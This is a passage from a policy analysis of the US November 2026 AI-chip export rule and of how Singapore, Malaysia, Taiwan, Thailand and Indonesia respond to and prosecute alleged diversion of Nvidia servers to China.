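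The AI Diffusion Rule tried to control how much computing power each country could accumulate, whereas the November rule sets no such cap and concentrates on diversion and Chinese use. US cloud companies benefit most from the change in Malaysia, because they can send unlimited chips there. British and Japanese cloud companies lose the route that universal status would have given them.

### Does the evidence support the choice of countries?

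Bureaucracy Times objects that the rule doesn't give evidence for each country. Public evidence is fairly strong for the four Southeast Asian countries. Journalists traced servers in Shanghai to a sale in Singapore, and US and Taiwanese prosecutors allege that smugglers used Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as stops or false destinations. Most of these allegations are unproved, but they come from several separate investigations.

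Brazil is harder to explain because it does not appear in any of the smuggling cases described earlier. BIS may have unpublished intelligence, or may expect smugglers to move to Brazil as smuggling through Southeast Asia gets harder. But a government that restricts trade with a large country on these grounds should be able to give at least a general reason.

There is also evidence of diversion through some countries that BIS left out. C4ADS found shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China through India as well as Malaysia and Vietnam. The Taiwanese case included a batch that went through Japan. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly passed through Taiwan before reaching the buyer. But requiring licenses for shipments to Taiwan would disrupt the factories that make most of the world's AI servers, and India and Japan are important U.S. partners.

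Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because central billing can explain it. The revenue figure also doesn't show how much trade the new requirement covers, since it can include servers billed in Singapore but delivered outside the five countries, to Norway for example.

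In Malaysia, people in the industry estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. However, Amir Hamzah Azizan, the country's second finance minister, says the largest cloud companies there are mostly Western and mainly use the capacity themselves. Both could be true if Chinese companies rent from smaller operators, but the trade ministry has no customer data to check this. Renting is not diversion, so a large Chinese share is a better argument for the worldwide data-centre test than for licensing every local buyer.

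### Objections to the rule

Local companies have reason to complain that the rule favours their American competitors. A US cloud company can promise a customer in Kuala Lumpur new chips by a certain date, while a Malaysian one has to make that promise conditional on BIS approval. The best defence of the rule is that American companies are easier to investigate, since prosecutors can subpoena their records and BIS can fine them. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, similarly expects deals that ultimately serve US companies to be simpler to verify than those for customers from other countries.

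That defence is weaker for companies from US allies. A British bank can buy servers for its London office without a licence but needs one for its Singapore office, although both offices have the same headquarters, owners and managers. BIS could extend the exclusion to companies from allied countries that agree to file the same monthly reports.

Delays could also slow Malaysia's economy. In a worst case, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that growth could be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of ongoing construction. The effect would be small beside the growth of about 5% that Malaysia expects for 2026, but it would fall mainly on one industry. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion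 of the RM350.4 billion of investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

Shares in YTL Power, whose parent company is an Nvidia cloud partner in Malaysia, fell by an eighth in the week before BIS released the rule. Investors were already worried about the company's exposure to Megaspeed, so the rule can't explain the sector's whole decline.

Critics of export controls often argue that buyers who can't get American chips will buy Chinese ones. This risk is limited for now because Huawei makes few chips and Chinese companies want many of them. Foreign buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips would also risk breaking US rules. The critics' argument will become stronger if Huawei expands production and US licensing remains slow.

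Diversion may also move to countries that are not on the list. This seems to have happened before, because most of the alleged schemes since 2023 have used Southeast Asian countries that BIS left out when it extended the licence requirement that year. BIS can now add countries without writing a new framework, but it has to notice the new route first. It did not require licences for sales to Singapore until November 2026, although Megaspeed had aroused suspicion in 2024.

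### Responses from Singapore and Malaysia

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore's government tracks how data centres there use the chips and can help the US check companies in the country. He expected the effect on goods passing through Singapore to be manageable, and was more concerned about chips for local companies. The same day, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, met Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology. One possible model is the UAE's list of approved recipients, which lets BIS keep a general licence requirement while exempting companies it trusts.

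Malaysia also promised to comply, and Johari said the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once the United States had explained the licensing requirements. On 1 December he told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He also urged operators to go ahead with their projects, saying that the restrictions affected only the most advanced American chips. This does little to reassure operators building AI data centres, because they need those chips.

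Johari's admission supports BIS's concern about diversion, because a government that doesn't know who imports the chips can hardly tell whether they have left. The two governments could help each other, since BIS will receive monthly reports on American companies' chips in Malaysia and licence applications for everyone else's. If BIS shared the names and quantities with Malaysian customs, officials there could check whether the same servers later appeared in export declarations.

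Even with that list, Malaysia might not learn who uses the chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Companies that provide only the building, power and cooling may themselves know little about the final users. Such a local operator would struggle to answer the questions a seller must now ask before applying to BIS.

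## What do the hub governments enforce under their own laws?

A hub government cannot prosecute anyone for breaking the EAR, which are American rules. Police in Singapore, for example, have to look for an offence under Singaporean law in the same conduct. So far, prosecutors in the hubs have relied more on laws against fraud, forgery, breach of trust and money laundering than on export law.

If the company in Kuala Lumpur that bought the 40 servers from the distributor in Singapore sends them on to Shenzhen without a US licence, that is an unlawful reexport under US law. Singaporean police would instead investigate whether the distributor lied. It may have committed fraud if it told the server maker that it would use the servers itself, and it may have made a false declaration if it lied to customs about where they were going. Malaysia has required a permit for the shipment to Shenzhen since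 July 2025, so sending the servers without one is unlicensed strategic trade even if nobody lied.

Each of these offences leaves a gap. Fraud requires a dishonest statement, so a buyer who tells a complicit supplier the truth may not commit it. A false declaration is hard to prove without records from where the goods ended up. A permit rule applies even when nobody lies, but it covers only the goods and movements the government has chosen to control.

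### Singapore's policy on foreign controls

Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that the country has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. That position covers the US controls on AI chips, which are unilateral. Singapore's own Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows multilateral arrangements, including those of the United Nations Security Council.

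Singapore still expects companies to take foreign controls into account where they apply, although this isn't a legal duty. Its customs service helps US investigators when it considers this appropriate. Tan added that the authorities would investigate any company that used deception to evade export controls, and prosecutors brought the first charges of this kind later that month.

### The Aperia case

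The main Singaporean case concerns servers that companies bought from Dell, Supermicro and Asus and sent to Malaysia. Prosecutors have added defendants in stages.

| Date | Defendants | Main charges |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Alan Wei and Aaron Woon of the Aperia Group; Li Ming, linked to Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud |
| April 2026 | Jenny Lim of the Aperia Group | Fraud |
| July 2026 | Three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life; further charges against the four individuals | Fraud; money laundering for Wei, Woon and Lim; fraudulent trading for Li |
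| November 2026 | Shi Bingjie and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquiring the proceeds of crime |

Wei was Aperia's chief executive, Woon its head of sales and Lim its chief financial officer. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that between November 2023 and February 2025 they allegedly told the three suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly posed as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and told Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out.

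Suppliers ask who the end user is largely because of US law. Singapore can then punish a false answer without enforcing the US rule behind the question. Prosecutors have to prove that the answer was dishonest, but not that any server reached China. This makes the case easier to bring, but a conviction would not establish where the servers went.

The November charges extend liability to Aperia's customers. If Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, they are the proceeds of crime, and a company that buys them with reasonable grounds to believe this commits its own offence. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi, who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, faces 41 charges, one for each transaction.

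The servers cost a little over $100 million, or about $109,000 each. That is less than half of the $281,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for each H100 server in the California case. Many of the 917 servers may therefore have held older chips, fewer chips, or no chips under US export controls. The Singaporean authorities say only that the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips.

Fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, according to IBTimes Singapore's *Singapore Charges 3, Including Chinese National*. Shi faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of S$500,000 on each charge. The companies face a maximum fine of S$1 million or twice the proceeds, whichever is higher. If the court counted the full price of the servers as proceeds, the two companies' fines could reach about S$258 million (2 × S$129 million). The police have also blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized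 about S$1 million from bank accounts.

None of these charges had been proved by mid-November 2026, 21 months after the first charges. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. In February 2025, the police were investigating 22 people and companies. Prosecutors have since charged five people and six companies, though not necessarily all from that group.

Singapore tracks the chips in its own data centres, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the government does not have full information on where chips end up when they only pass through its companies' accounts. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, he said the two governments were working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". Under this arrangement, US officials would check compliance with US rules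 while Singapore prosecuted people who broke its own laws.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia is the only one of these governments that has written an export rule specifically for American AI chips. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export or reexport the chips, or to move them through Malaysia to another country, whether or not they change carriers on the way, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The legal basis is the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Under the Act's catch-all provision, a company must also notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse them.

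Malaysia's export permit rule for chips followed pressure from Washington. It doesn't cover imports, which need no licence, according to The Straits Times. Customs officers can ask an exporter for a permit, but they can't check the shipment against a national record of how many chips the exporter imported.

The government has not announced a prosecution under the rule. On 12 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later reexported them. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against such reexports. This review is surprising because the permit rule had begun 16 months earlier. The minister may have been referring to shipments from before July 2025, which needed no such permit,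 or the government may doubt that the rule is strong enough.

Johari also had no plans at that point to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. He said he couldn't see which law would apply if a company buys GPUs for its own use in a data centre, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The ministry began checking Speedmatrix's chips with customs soon afterwards. But the permit rule is limited in the way he described, and it does not stop a data-centre operator from renting its chips to Chinese companies, since the chips never leave the country.

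### Malaysia's plan for data centres

Johari announced on the same day that data centres would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. The government also wants to know who operates each data centre, where it is and which large cloud companies are behind it. It has approved 117 projects, of which 55 are operating.

The duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). This exempts most ordinary data centres, but it also means the scope of a Malaysian law could change whenever BIS changes its thresholds. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The trade ministry is already gathering information about customers.

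Import figures would let officials calculate how many chips a data centre should have:

Chips on site = chips imported or bought locally − chips exported with a permit − chips resold locally or scrapped

An inspector could compare the result with a count of the chips. The comparison would be much stronger if operators also had to give serial numbers, since otherwise a data centre could borrow chips for the inspection. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give them, or whether officials would visit the sites.

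Electricity use is a rougher check. At the power use estimated above for OBON's servers, a data centre with 22,000 GPUs would draw about 50 MW at full load. If it drew only 25 MW, half the chips could be missing, or customers could be using them less. If a tenth were missing, power use would fall by about 5 MW, which ordinary changes in workload could hide. The Vanguard USA reports that Tom's Hardware considers it virtually impossible to work out the number of GPUs from electricity use alone. Electricity figures could still help officials choose which data centres to inspect.

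Malaysia will also charge operators for capacity they reserve but don't use. An operator that books 100 MW and uses 50 MW will pay for all 100. As a side effect, the charge could make it more expensive for a front company to reserve power just to look like a genuine data centre.

### Taiwan's Keelung case

Taiwan is more a hub for making and shipping servers than for renting them out. In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people over the sale of 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* calls this Taiwan's first known crackdown on the black market in such chips.

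The investigation began when coast guard officers looking into drug smuggling found a man declaring exports of AI servers with false documents, according to *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN. The authorities carried out searches on 20 May and again on 29 June, when they targeted Supermicro's Taiwanese office, the server distributor Albatron and the data-centre company Chief Telecom. Supermicro denied that its office had been searched.

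On 30 June a court ordered two Supermicro employees and an Albatron executive detained without visitors. The judge found a risk that they would flee or coordinate their stories, according to UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法出口案...青雲主管、美超微2業務員 法官裁定收押禁見*. Two other Supermicro employees were free on bail of NT$100,000 and NT$50,000. The authorities detained the Nvidia manager in July, which brought the number in detention to seven.

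The servers' official buyer was Feihu Technology, which Nvidia had vetted and placed on a list of approved customers. UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* describes how Feihu's original customer ran short of money. Feihu feared that Nvidia would remove it from the list if the order fell through, so it allegedly found buyers in China through Albatron. One Supermicro employee then discovered that a colleague was selling to China and threatened to expose him unless given a share of the servers to sell.

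To pass the suppliers' checks, Feihu allegedly said that it was the end user and would install the servers in a room it rented from Chief Telecom. A Chief Telecom manager helped make the arrangement look real when staff from Nvidia and Supermicro visited in September 2025. Feihu had only a price quote for the room, not a lease. According to prosecutors, the Nvidia manager knew this, hid it from the company's reviewers and pressed for approval before they had finished.

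Supermicro delivered the servers in batches of 2, 64 and 64. The alleged routes account for all of them.

| Servers | Alleged route |
|---|---|
| 16 | Directly to China |
| 50 | Through Indonesia to China |
| 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong to China |
| 56 | Prepared for export to Japan, but still in Taiwan |

Customs stopped the last group by asking for an export permit for strategic high-tech goods, and the forged papers that followed helped expose the scheme. Supermicro said its cooperation helped the authorities seize 50 servers, according to ServerNews, but the number in the indictment is 56. The investigators may have found the other six later.

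Prosecutors put the illegal profit on the 74 servers that reached China at more than NT$600 million, or about NT$8 million per server (roughly $260,000 at NT$31 to the dollar). If each server cost $540,000, as estimated earlier, the sellers added nearly 50%, close to the markup the Financial Times found in China. The people accused of helping from inside the suppliers earned far less. The two Supermicro employees each received bonuses between NT$1 million and NT$3 million.

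### The law behind the Taiwanese charges

The main charges are forgery and breach of trust, although a missing export permit stopped the last shipment. Breach of trust applies when someone who manages another's affairs, such as an employee, harms that person or company for gain. These charges make Nvidia and Supermicro the alleged victims of their own staff, and the suppliers' internal rules on end users help define the crime. In Singapore, the people accused of lying were outsiders, so fraud fit better.

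Three defendants also face charges under the Securities and Exchange Act. They allegedly used false invoices for installation work to take nearly NT$40 million from Albatron, a listed company. One of the three was not among the eight people charged over the exports, so some reports give eight defendants and others nine. The owner of Feihu is missing, and the authorities have issued a warrant for his arrest.

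Prosecutors are seeking five years in prison for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, three years for two others and 18 months for the man who declared the exports. They have recommended leniency for Albatron's general manager, who confessed. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that five years is the maximum. The comparable US charge carries up to 20 years per violation.

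The companies have faced only light consequences so far. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Supermicro of any wrongdoing. The Taipei Exchange, where Albatron's shares trade, fined Albatron NT$1 million, which is less than the alleged profit on a single server. The fine was for serious failures in the company's controls on buying and selling, according to SETN's *違法轉運高階伺服器至中國！青雲高層遭聲押 櫃買祭百萬重罰* (2026).

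Supermicro says its cooperation led to the arrests of its former employees, but Singapore's home affairs ministry says the company gave only limited cooperation in the separate investigation of Megaspeed, CNA reported. Supermicro's cooperation matters to both governments because cases based on lies to a supplier depend heavily on the supplier's records.

### Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand has not announced a case against OBON, the Bangkok company that US officials suspect of sending Supermicro servers to Alibaba. Alibaba denies business ties with OBON. AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* describes OBON as linked to Thailand's national AI initiative. An investigation could therefore embarrass the government, although the link doesn't show that officials knew of any diversion.

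The most immediate change in Thailand came from a supplier, Nvidia. Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reported on 26 November that the company had told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to suspend deliveries of its advanced AI servers.

Indonesia has not announced its own case either, although Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 50 servers passed through the country in early 2026. Indonesian police confirmed that the FBI had asked them to investigate suspected smuggling involving Megaspeed, but The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) reports that they denied carrying out any searches. Their denial contradicts the unnamed official who described a police search and empty server racks.

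The Indonesian government has responded to the November 2026 rule by reviewing its effects, consulting industry and offering the United States technical talks. In CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, researcher M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan suggests that Indonesia examine its import data to find out how many AI chips enter the country and which data centres use them. This would give Indonesia some of the information that Malaysia plans to collect by law.

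### How the governments compare

| Government | Legal basis used | Duty on companies | Cases | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Fraud and money-laundering law | Be truthful to suppliers and customs; no general duty to follow US rules | Five people and six companies charged | Up to 20 years for fraud; up to 10 years for each proceeds charge |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | Obtain a permit before US AI chips leave; planned disclosure of imports and power use | No announced prosecution | None imposed under the permit rule |
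| Taiwan | Forgery, breach of trust and securities law | Obtain a permit for strategic high-tech exports | Nine people charged, one more wanted | Up to five years sought; NT$1 million fine for Albatron |
| Thailand | No announced case | No announced AI-chip rule | None | None |
| Indonesia | No announced case | No announced AI-chip rule | FBI request received | None |

Of the Singaporean and Taiwanese investigations, one began with an anonymous tip and the other with a drug investigation. Neither began with a US request, which weakens the claim that hub governments act only when Washington tells them to. But the reliance on outside leads also suggests that their routine checks do not find much, although Taiwan's permit check did stop 56 servers after 74 had already left.

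### Chinese tenants and American suppliers

Malaysia has the hardest choice between its trading partners. American companies accounted for about RM60 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, while China and Singapore accounted for about RM38 billion each, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Strict rules on who may rent chips could drive away the Chinese tenants who use perhaps half of the country's data-centre capacity, but the United States could refuse more licences if the rules are lax.

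These interests conflict less than they seem, because many Chinese tenants come to Malaysia for American chips they cannot freely buy at home. If Malaysia lost its supply of those chips, it would probably lose much of this Chinese business as well as the American business. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links. Malaysian builders already work mainly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

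Hub governments have good reason to stop AI servers from being smuggled but much less reason to stop them from being rented out. A smuggled server leaves the country and brings it little beyond a reseller's profit, while rental income pays for local buildings, electricity and staff. The governments' actions so far fit these incentives. The charges in Singapore and Taiwan concern false statements about hardware, and Malaysia's permit rule concerns hardware leaving the country. None of these governments has announced a general ban on renting AI chips to Chinese companies.

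Few of the chips billed in Singapore are used there, so it depends less on Chinese tenants than Malaysia does. But it has more to lose as a base for foreign business. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently announced new activities there. Prosecuting fraud protects Singapore's reputation as a base for foreign business without committing it to the American side of a trade dispute.

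Neutrality is also practical because US policy changed repeatedly between 2025 and 2026. A hub that had copied the 2025 rules would have been blocking H200 sales to China while BIS was approving them. Singapore doesn't need to amend its fraud law when the US changes a threshold.

But a neutral government has little control over its supply of chips. BIS has warned that it may respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations if countries tolerate evasion, and Nvidia's suspension of deliveries did not depend on any local law. Malaysia has already moved some way from strict neutrality by advising its data centres not to serve the companies that BIS listed alongside Megaspeed. Because the advice was not binding, Malaysia could cooperate without giving the US list legal force.
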